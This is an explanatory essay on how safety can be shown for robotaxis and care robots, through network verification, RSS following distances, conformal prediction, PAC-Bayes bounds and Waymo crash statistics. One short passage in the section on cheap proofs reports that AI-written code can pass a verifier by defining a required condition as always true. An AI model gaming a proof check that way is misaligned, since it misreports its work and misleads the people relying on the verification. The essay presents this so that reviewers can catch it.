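f(*x*′) = f(*x*) for every *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for all *i*

Here *f* is the network's answer, *i* runs over the numbers that make up the image, and ε is the most that any of those numbers may change. If the formula holds and the answer for *x* is right, the answer stays right for every image within ε of *x*. Testing cannot show this, because even a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 3,072 numbers. If each could only stay the same or move one step up or down, there would be about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images to test.

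Verification tools instead calculate bounds on a network's output. Suppose a toy network has two inputs, *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.2, and each can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction. The network has two neurons, *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.7), and it reports a pedestrian if *h*₁ − *h*₂ is positive. Taken separately, *h*₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and *h*₂ between 0 and 0.3. These bounds allow a difference as low as −0.1, so they don't prove that the network always reports a pedestrian. The tool then considers two cases. If *x*₁ + *x*₂ is below 0.7, *h*₂ is zero and the difference is at least 0.2. Otherwise, the difference equals 0.7 − 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.1. The difference is positive in both cases, so the network reports a pedestrian for every permitted input.

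Each neuron whose output may or may not be zero can double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons could produce about a billion. The best tools therefore try to compute bounds tight enough to make most splits unnecessary.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how much these tools have improved. One long-standing test problem uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs describing the state of the aircraft. Some of the original proofs took days and others never finished, whereas the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per property. With so few inputs, a proof can cover a whole region of possible flights, not just inputs close to one example. An eldercare robot could use a similar network to set its grip from a few readings, such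 as the weight of a cup and how fast it is slipping. An engineer might then verify the grip for every reading the sensors can produce.

Images are much harder. For one set of problems, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods that make them easier to verify, then gave the leading tool up to 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results for three of them:

| Test images | ε | Right answer | Right answer with proof |
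|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (64 × 64 pixels, 200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The tool proved stability for only two-thirds of the CIFAR-10 images, even when each colour value could change by at most 0.8% of its range. Networks trained for provability are also less accurate than ordinary ones, which classify well over 95% of these images correctly.

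The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters. Two image classifiers use the transformer design, as today's vision-language models do, but they have at most 76,000 parameters each because their designers shrank them to make verification manageable. A vision-language model usually has billions.

The verification tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, solved 2,637 problems in the main track but also gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, while the winner gave one. Some of the disputed answers are due to rounding. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds at each step, so the running network can differ slightly from the one in the proof. The organisers want to eventually require tools to output a proof that a separate program can check.

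### Why a change in pixels is not a change in the weather

Such proofs help a robotaxi only if its camera images lie within ε of verified images, which they almost never do on a street. An ε of 8/255 lets each colour value change by about 3% of its range. Dusk darkens nearly the whole image by far more than that, and a raindrop on the lens replaces a patch of it. Even turning the camera by the width of one pixel can change a pixel at the edge of a dark coat from black to white.

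Raising ε, the maximum change allowed to each pixel, makes the guarantee impossible for any network to meet before it covers a pixel that turns from black to white. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), that pixel changes by 1, but an ε of 0.5 already allows any picture to become a uniform grey rectangle. The network would then have to classify the same rectangle as a pedestrian, because it lies within ε of a photo of one, and as an empty road, because it lies within ε of a photo of that too.

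The competition includes traffic-sign classifiers whose designers asked for proofs that brightness changes of up to 15 steps in images of German signs would not alter the classification. One classifier correctly identified 96% of German test signs, but only 88% of Belgian signs and 82% of Chinese ones, even though the designers had kept only sign types that the countries share. The designers could not have predicted that drop from a proof about brightness changes.

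Researchers can instead choose changes with a physical meaning. The competition's MetaRoom problems concern an indoor robot whose camera moves or turns slightly, for example by up to 0.00001 metres in either direction. A robot rolling at half a metre per second covers that distance in 20 microseconds. Covering one metre along a single line would take 50,000 of these 0.00002-metre intervals end to end.

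Another option is to verify the network together with a learned image generator. In one set of problems, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a scene with a vehicle at that distance. The tool tries to prove that the network being verified estimates the distance correctly for all generator inputs within a small range. A developer could build a similar generator for fog or snow, but the proof would apply only to conditions that the generator can draw, and someone would still have to compare its images with real fog or snow.

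### A safe following distance

A developer can avoid reasoning about pixels by starting after perception, with the positions and speeds of the objects on the road. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, do this in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. RSS formalises five rules of careful driving, such as not cutting in recklessly. The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front, and it leads to a minimum following distance:

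*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *v*₀²/2*B*

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The speeds of the rear and front cars are *v*ᵣ and *v*₀. The rear car responds after a time ρ and may accelerate at up to *a* until then. It then brakes at *b* or more, while the front car brakes at *B* or less.

Suppose that both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 3 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s²:

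- Before it responds, the rear car travels 7.5 m at its original speed, plus 0.4 m because it may be accelerating. By then it is doing 16.5 m/s.
- Braking from 16.5 m/s at 4 m/s² takes another 16.5²/8 = 34.0 m.
- The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 15²/16 = 14.1 m.

The rear car therefore needs a gap of 7.5 + 0.4 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 m.

The proof that this is enough has two steps. The first shows that the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, because the rear car may brake less hard than the front one, so the formula only needs to consider those two moments. The second extends the result to a whole journey. Whenever the gap shrinks to *d*, the rear car begins its response, and either the gap becomes safe again, and the same argument applies from that point, or the car stops without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked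 proof that a car following RSS avoids collisions in the direction of travel, along with a method for turning the verified model into code without losing the guarantee.

The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the distance rises to 30.7 m. If a wet road reduces the rear car's own braking to 3 m/s², it rises to 39.2 m. If the front car hits a lorry and stops instantly, the rear car needs 41.9 m, the same as for a parked car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that always assuming this worst case, by treating every car ahead as stationary, would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the braking values, but the later standard IEEE 2846 does not set them.

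The aim of RSS is that the car never causes a crash, and that no crashes happen if everyone follows the rules. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if its neighbour swerves into it.

The formula takes the gap and both speeds as given, so the proof assumes correct perception. If the front car is travelling at 13 m/s but the sensors measure 15 m/s, the rear car will keep a gap of 27.8 m when it needs 31.3 m. If perception misses the front car, there is no distance to check, and the rear car can drive into it even though its planning software follows every rule.

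Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle perception errors statistically. They propose using at least two independent subsystems, each able to detect any object. They argue that their full method can support a claimed fatality rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, instead of around a billion.

An argument of this kind depends mostly on the failures being independent. If a camera system and a radar system each miss a dangerous object once in 100,000 hours, independent misses would coincide only once in 10 billion hours, as with the duplicate brakes. But if one in a hundred of the camera's misses has a cause that also defeats the radar, such as heavy spray from a lorry, both fail about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. On average, 100,000 hours of recordings would contain about 0.01 such events, so the developer would probably never discover the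 shared cause.

### Limiting the force of an arm

A force limit on a care robot's arm does not depend on perception, so it holds in the dark, with a broken camera, and when the software mistakes a resident for furniture. If the elbow motor can produce at most 10 newton metres and the gripper is 0.4 m from the elbow, the arm can push with at most 10/0.4 = 25 newtons, about the weight of a 2.5 kg bag. The limit depends only on the robot's own body, which the maker designed and can measure, whereas RSS also needs assumptions about other drivers.

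But the calculation covers only a steady push with the gripper. The arm could press with 200 newtons on a finger caught 5 cm from the elbow. A moving arm also has momentum, which a motor limit does not remove. Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 2 kg, moving at 0.5 m/s, hits a hand resting on a table, and the hand resists like a spring with a stiffness *k* of 75,000 newtons per metre. The peak force is *v*√(*mk*), or about 194 newtons. The maker therefore has to limit the motor, limit the arm's speed and cover the joints, and all three measures work without a camera.

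This approach suits a robot that holds out a water bottle but not one that lifts people, because an arm limited to 25 newtons cannot lift a person, and an arm strong enough to do so can also hurt them. Lowering the limit also makes the robot more likely to drop the person.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee, but it works for a learned function of any size because it uses only the function's past errors. For example, a robot handing a cup to a resident might have to predict where her hand will be one second later. The developers record 99 reaches, measure the error of each prediction, and use the 90th smallest error, say 6 cm, as a safety margin. The next error will be within this margin with a probability of at least 90%.

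*Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026), which applies the method to robot control, gives the general statement. For *k* past errors in increasing order, Z₍₁₎ to Z₍ₖ₎, and a new error Z,

Pr[Z ≤ Z₍ᵣ₎] ≥ 1 − δ, where *r* = ⌈(*k* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. If the new reach is no different in kind from the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 90 of them it does not exceed the margin. This argument does not depend on how the predictor works.

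The formula also sets a minimum number of past cases, *k* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. A failure probability of 10% requires nine, and one in a million requires 999,999. Developers can simulate the cases instead of recording them. For example, *Parameter-Robust MPPI* handles unknown physical parameters by sampling possible values and calculating how the robot would move with each. Simulated cases are easier to produce, but the guarantee then also depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

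The strongest assumption is that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Formally, the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probabilities. The assumption fails if a resident's tremor gets worse or a new resident reaches differently.

The robot can break it too. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that updating the safety margins changes how the robots behave, which may change the errors the margins were meant to cover. In the example, a robot with a wider margin would stop further away, so the resident would have to stretch for her cup, and the 99 recorded reaches would no longer represent how she moves.

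When conditions change slightly, the guaranteed coverage falls from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − ρ, where ρ is the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this for a method that decides when to stop a long calculation, but the same reasoning applies here. Nobody can know ρ for next winter in advance, but a shift of 0.05 would lower a 90% guarantee to 85%, which may be tolerable. The same shift would lower a 99.9999% guarantee to just under 95%, so even a modest shift can remove nearly all the benefit of a million calibration cases.

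*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota, 2026) states that the safety guarantees of a conventional conformal planner "collapse" once the surroundings change. The paper's own planner uses a generative model to produce data for the new surroundings and widens the margins to allow for errors in that model. It stayed safe under several kinds of shift, but it was tested in a simulator. A real deployment would also need evidence of how far the generated surroundings might differ from the real ones.

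### What an average can hide

Even when the cases do match, 90% coverage is an average over all of them. If nine-tenths of a robotaxi's encounters with pedestrians happen by day, and the margin is large enough in 95% of those but only 45% of the night-time ones, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The guarantee holds even though the margin is too small in most night-time encounters. Similarly, in a care home with ten residents who use the robot equally often, coverage could be 95% for nine of them and 45% for the tenth, who has Parkinson's disease.

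The developers can calibrate each group separately. With 99 recorded reaches from the resident with Parkinson's, they could calculate a margin for her alone. However, her reaches in the morning may differ from those in the evening, when her medicine is wearing off, and dividing the groups further requires more recordings. A robotaxi team that gave every combination of conditions its own group would have no examples for most of them. A guarantee for every condition therefore still requires listing the conditions and collecting examples of each.

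The figure is also an average over the calibration sets the developers might have collected. A particular set of 99 reaches typically gives a true coverage within about three percentage points of 90%, but an unlucky one could do worse. A larger set reduces this error but does not narrow the gap between day and night.

### PAC-Bayes bounds and the Princeton drone

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to the predictions of an already trained model, while PAC-Bayes bounds put an upper limit on how often a trained policy will fail in places where it has never been. The name combines "probably approximately correct", a standard kind of guarantee in learning theory, with the Bayesian use of a prior distribution.

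Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues at Princeton University extended the method to robot control in work they first released in 2018. They trained policies on a set of example environments and calculated a bound on the policies' performance in new ones. They ran simulations and also flew a small commercial drone, the Parrot Swing, through different arrangements of obstacles. The demonstration was important because the guarantee concerned a physical robot's performance in new surroundings and allowed for complicated policies such as neural networks.

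One common version of the bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of *N* training environments,

C ≤ Ĉ + √[(KL + ln(2√*N*/δ)) / 2*N*]

C is the average failure rate in new environments and Ĉ is the rate in the training environments. The developers train a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy, and the robot draws one at random. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved this distribution from the one the developers fixed beforehand. A large KL means the policies may have fitted the quirks of the training environments, so the bound is looser.

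Suppose a drone fails in 5% of 1,000 training environments, with KL = 10 and δ = 0.01. The square root is 0.097, so the bound allows a failure rate of up to 14.7% in new environments. With 100,000 environments and the same KL, it allows up to 6.0%. Tighter versions of the bound exist, but the failure rates here are far above those that aviation engineers work with.

The bound also requires the training environments to be independent draws from the same distribution as the future ones. In a laboratory, researchers can satisfy this exactly by having a computer place the obstacles at random for both training and testing. The Hobbit trials, however, selected homes by strict criteria, so even a perfect calculation from them would apply only to homes selected the same way. A care agency could do better by choosing homes at random from its own list of clients, although next year's clients might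 still differ.

### Guaranteed safe AI

All these results cover one component or one type of manoeuvre. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, developers would support a safety claim with three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
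- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, in a form that others can check

RSS fits this pattern on a small scale. Its world model consists of cars with limited acceleration and braking, and its specification is that the rear car never hits the front one. Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply the pattern to much more capable systems. They argue that society already demands high safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that AI developers should carry a similar burden of proof above some level of risk or capability. They think the necessary research could plausibly succeed and that the resulting systems could compete with AI that lacks such guarantees.

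The main objection, made by Andrew Dickson in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that proofs apply to symbols and nobody can model the physical world closely enough to transfer strong guarantees to it. If so, a proof about a modelled street, even if its logic were correct, would offer little protection on a real one.

Applied as a general rule, this objection would also rule out the calculations about modelled bridges and brakes that engineers rely on every day. A model also doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as it includes everything that might. RSS allows for any braking by the front car up to a set limit, so it doesn't need to predict when that car will brake. Its guarantee holds within that limit.

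A model that allows for every possibility can make the machine useless. If a child may run out from behind any parked SUV, for example, the car has to pass every one at a crawl. The developer can either exclude some of these cases, leaving those children outside the guarantee, or assign them a probability, which has to come from data. Neither choice is mathematical. Car-following avoids this problem because allowing for the worst case requires only a somewhat longer gap.

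Modeling the human body raises the same difficulty. A world model for a lifting robot would have to include how the person's skin, joints and bones respond to force, which differs greatly even between two women of the same weight. If the maker assumed the most fragile patient imaginable, the robot could hardly touch anyone. The simulated person in the AIREC experiment could not feel pain, so a proof within that simulation would not have ruled out a painful lift.

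The proposal is still useful because it requires a written world model, whose assumptions outsiders can challenge more easily than assumptions hidden in a training set. But no published model of a city street or an old person's body seems good enough to support a guarantee for everything a robotaxi or eldercare robot does, and the specification would be as incomplete as any other. The approach is realistic for parts of the job, such as following distance and grip force.

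### Cheap proofs about software

Producing proofs used to be a serious obstacle because experts needed years to verify even a modest program, but this is changing quickly. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, which Anthropic published in October 2026 with its partner Theorem, reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

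The team started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement. For 239 of these test programs, Claude then wrote a proof that the program would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes. A small, trusted program called the Rocq kernel checked the proofs, so nobody had to rely on Claude's reasoning. The number of possible inputs to each test program has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have established the same result.

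This guarantee covers all conditions of a certain kind. It is possible because a program's input is a string of bytes, and mathematicians can define the set of all such strings exactly.

It still depends on a model of a computer. The proofs assume a RISC-V processor, a simplified Linux and a program that does one thing at a time. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem's own remark that most people run these libraries on other types of processor and link them to a different system library. Leip's company, the security firm Zellic, has since published a proof for a program on the common x86 type. Among other things, that proof assumes that the program runs on a particular processor and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. Even so, a computer is far easier to model than a street, because its makers designed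 it to follow a written instruction set and sell millions of nearly identical copies.

As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in the statement being proved matter more. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing specifications and choosing models are now the bottleneck. Their employer sells verification, which gives them an interest in this claim, but it has independent support. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examines how AI-written code can pass a verifier without meeting the real requirement. In the simplest case, the proof depends on a condition that the AI has defined as always true. An AI that had to prove "the robot calls for help after a fall" could define "calls for help" as true in every situation, and the verifier would accept the proof. A person therefore has to read the definitions, though these are much shorter than the proofs.

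A robotaxi company could already prove that its software calculates the RSS distance correctly and always passes the resulting brake command to the motors. A care-robot maker could already prove that no sequence of messages makes the arm exceed its speed limit, as long as the motor and its sensors work. Tolmach and Klaus add that attempting a proof is worthwhile even if it isn't finished, because writing a formal model exposes bugs. They cite an engineer at Anthropic who used an AI model in this way and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts.

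A proof that the code matched the design would probably not have prevented the Uber crash in Tempe. The braking delay and the discarded position records were part of the design, so the proof would have succeeded.

A camera frame is also a string of bytes, usually well under 64 megabytes. With today's methods, a company could plausibly prove that its image-decoding software will not crash on any frame a robotaxi could record, in any weather. But "no pedestrian" is the right output for a frame only if nobody was standing in the road, and no definition of the program or its input includes that information.

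## What counting miles, hours and injuries can show

A robotaxi operator can count how often its cars hurt people, even though no proof about the software can establish that the street ahead is really empty. Counting injuries does not require understanding how the learned models work. The operator needs a fair figure for human drivers as a comparison, and a great many miles of driving, because the worst injuries are rare.

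### The rule of three

Suppose that a machine completes *n* trials without a failure, and that each trial has the same independent chance *p* of failing. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the highest failure rate still compatible with the run is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a robot hands over 3,000 cups without a spill, its maker can claim with 95% confidence that it spills no more than one in a thousand.

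*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove. To show that its fatality rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (2.996 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

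This is the best case, since it assumes that nobody dies. If a fleet's fatality rate were close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which its crashes would kill about 96 people. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

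That conclusion still holds for a new company with a hundred cars. But Waymo says its fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million miles in 16 months. The fleet had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, almost the RAND figure, although Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so the same miles provide much more evidence about how often they happen.

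### Three crashes instead of 58

Waymo reports that its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.82%. This implies 58 expected crashes (55/0.9482) and 3 actual ones.

Chance could have strongly affected a count as small as three. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare and independent events, gives a 95% interval of 0.62 to 8.77 for the underlying average. Dividing by 271.3 million miles gives between 0.002 and 0.032 serious crashes per million miles. Even the top of that interval is less than a sixth of the human benchmark of 0.21.

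Miscounting one or two cases would not change this result much. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit the back of a Waymo car waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records an incapacitating or fatal injury, so this crash may or may not be among the three. A fourth crash would lower the reduction to 93%. For the interval to reach the human rate, Waymo would have to have missed about 40 serious crashes, which is hard to believe because a federal order requires it to report them.

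The results for single cities need more care. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, and the chance of their having none is roughly one in 20,000. In Atlanta, they would have had only about 1.9, with about a 15% chance of having none, so Waymo's result there could easily be luck.

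### The human benchmark

Waymo calculates its human-driver benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads. Human drivers have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 0.10 in Phoenix, so Waymo weights the benchmark towards the areas where its own cars drive most.

It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and Waymo counts each of its own cars involved in a crash. Comparing Waymo's count with human crashes per mile would make the robotaxis look nearly twice as bad as they are.

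Many people never report their crashes to the police. For crashes with any injury, Waymo assumes that 32% go unreported and raises the human benchmark to 3.77 crashes per million miles. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction in these crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat better than they are on those two measures.

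Waymo still cannot adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages, and crash rates are higher late at night. Its cars are also newer than average, but *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study that found this explains little of the gap. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population, and 90% fewer than human drivers in recent models with driver-assistance features.

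The benchmark also averages over all drivers, including impaired ones, so it cannot show how Waymo compares with the "competent and careful human driver" of UN Regulation 185. Waymo says that a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo car. Police data follow the same practice, but it may hide a weakness specific to robotaxis. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo car that took a wrong route onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025. The car was not qualified for freeways, so it stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. An SUV swerved round it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained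 of back pain. Waymo's comparison would exclude this crash both because it happened on a freeway and because nobody hit the Waymo car.

### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has made its own comparison. For the study, *Rise of the machines*, researchers read the reports of 736 crashes of automated vehicles from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

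The method probably understates Waymo's advantage, because the human figures include only reported crashes, and about half go unreported. But it also depends on the researchers' judgement of what a reasonable person would do. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though it had driven few miles there. Much of this count is minor crashes, so it doesn't measure serious harm.

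No other American operator publishes enough mileage for such a comparison. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. But a company whose cars crashed ten times as often as human drivers would look normal by this method if its mix of crash types were the same as theirs.

The types of crash matter in Waymo's record too. These are some of its figures for crashes with any reported injury:

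| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |

The smallest improvement in the table is in rear-end crashes, where the Waymo car is usually in front. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. The reviewers found only one crash in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might plausibly have been partly responsible, the collision with the child in Santa Monica. However, they relied on Waymo's own reports, and a report that a car "stopped" does not show whether it stopped sensibly.

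According to Quartz, critics point out that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads, that severe crashes are few, and that much of the research comes from Waymo or its partners. The first criticism limits where the result applies. The other two are weaker now that the IIHS has obtained a similar figure for injuries. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, told Waymo (2026) that the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions. Overall, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average drivers on the same kinds of street.

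### Deaths

At least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars by the end of June 2026. The first crash was in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, when a speeding car ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, according to a law firm's page (DAM Firm's *Waymo Crash Data*). The second was in Tempe, Arizona, that September, when a motorcycle hit the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian. The rider fell into the next lane, where another car hit him, and he died in hospital, according to the crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026, when a car struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)). The Waymo car does not appear to have started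 any of the three collisions.

Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.7 per 100 million miles, but the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 2.7, or from about a twelfth of the 2013 American average to more than twice that average. The national average is also a poor comparison, because it includes rural roads and freeways and counts a death once even if three vehicles were in the crash. Waymo publishes no comparison for deaths alone, and says it has not driven enough miles to make one.

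Philip Koopman told The New Republic, in *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, that Waymo would need a billion miles. The distance needed to show that its cars beat the 2013 death rate depends on how much safer they really are. If they reduced deaths by 80% from that rate, about 580 million miles would give them an 87% chance of showing that they beat it. Waymo has already had three deaths, so it would have to reach about 710 million miles without a fourth. Koopman's figure is therefore reasonable, and at the present pace Waymo would reach a billion miles by about the end of 2029.

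### A good average and a bad street

Waymo argues that a fleet of its size regularly meets difficult situations, such as pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars, so its low crash rate shows that its cars can handle them. This argument works for common difficulties but fails for rare ones.

Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves a particular condition, such as a street with shallow flooding. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would then include about 27,000 such miles. Suppose also that its cars have 21 serious crashes per million miles in that condition, a hundred times the average driver's overall rate. The expected number of serious crashes there so far would be 0.57, with a 57% chance of none. The overall record would look almost the same either way. Waymo's cars did drive into flooded roads in 2026, while the company's published safety figures remained excellent.

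Counts of miles, hours and injuries cover only the conditions a fleet has operated in. Waymo says its data include no appreciable snowfall, so its crash rate gives no information about snow. The average crash rate is the right measure of the public's total risk, because rare conditions contribute little harm. But a guarantee for all foreseeable conditions must hold in each one, and someone whose street floods every spring needs to know how a robotaxi handles floods, which the average doesn't show.

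### Old miles and new software

Waymo's mileage total combines miles driven by all its software releases. Waymo says that dividing the miles by release would leave too few in each group, and that researchers also pooled versions when they studied earlier safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The combined total shows how the service has performed so far. Using it to predict how the next release will perform assumes that the new software is at least as safe as the old.

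Restarting the count with each release would be very demanding. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo drives about 17 million a month. By the rule of three, a month without a serious crash shows only that the rate is below 0.17 per million miles, slightly under the human benchmark of 0.21. Showing that the rate is below a tenth of the human benchmark would take 143 million miles, or about eight months, without a serious crash, and by then the company would probably have released a newer version.

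More frequent events can give an earlier warning. Waymo's cars have about 0.67 injury crashes of any severity per million miles, or 11 to 12 a month, so a doubling would probably stand out within a month. A doubling of serious crashes, from about one every five months to one every two or three, could go unnoticed for a year or more. But minor and serious crashes may have different causes. About half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and their number might not change if a new release became worse at detecting people in dark clothing.

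How useful earlier miles are as evidence about an updated system also depends on what changed. Engineers can often trace which situations a one-line edit to conventional code affects. But retraining a neural network may change all its parameters at once, so a fix to how it classifies traffic cones could also alter how it classifies a pram.

### The limits of testing

Aviation engineers have faced a harder version of this problem. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could show by testing that software fails less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years on a single computer. A thousand copies running in parallel would still take 340 years.

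In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London described how much confidence someone who knows nothing else about a system can have in it after it has run without failure. If every failure rate seems equally plausible beforehand, and the system then runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After a year without failure, the chance of a second such year is therefore only one half.

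Butler and Finelli also rejected relying on several independently written programs to check one another, because nobody can test their independence to the required level either. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested 27 separately written versions of one program in 1986. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same doubt applies to a camera system and a radar system meant to back each other up.

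Road data are still useful, because the human standard is much lower than the aviation one. At an average of 25 mph, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 270 times the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹. A large robotaxi fleet can drive enough miles within a few years to show that it does better than human drivers, but it could not drive enough to show that it meets the aviation figure in any useful time.

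### Adding what engineers already believe

Engineers usually learn something about a system from design reviews, component tests and simulation before it drives. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the driving record. It normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, but nobody knows enough to assign them all honestly, and an optimistic choice can produce almost any answer.

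Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and others developed, asks for much less. The engineer might commit only to the statement "I am 50% sure that the fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate." The method then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement. Let *p* be the human rate, ε the better rate and θ the engineer's confidence in it. In the least favourable case, the rate is either exactly ε, with probability θ, or only just worse than *p*. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no worse than *p* is

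θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−(*p* − ε)*n*))

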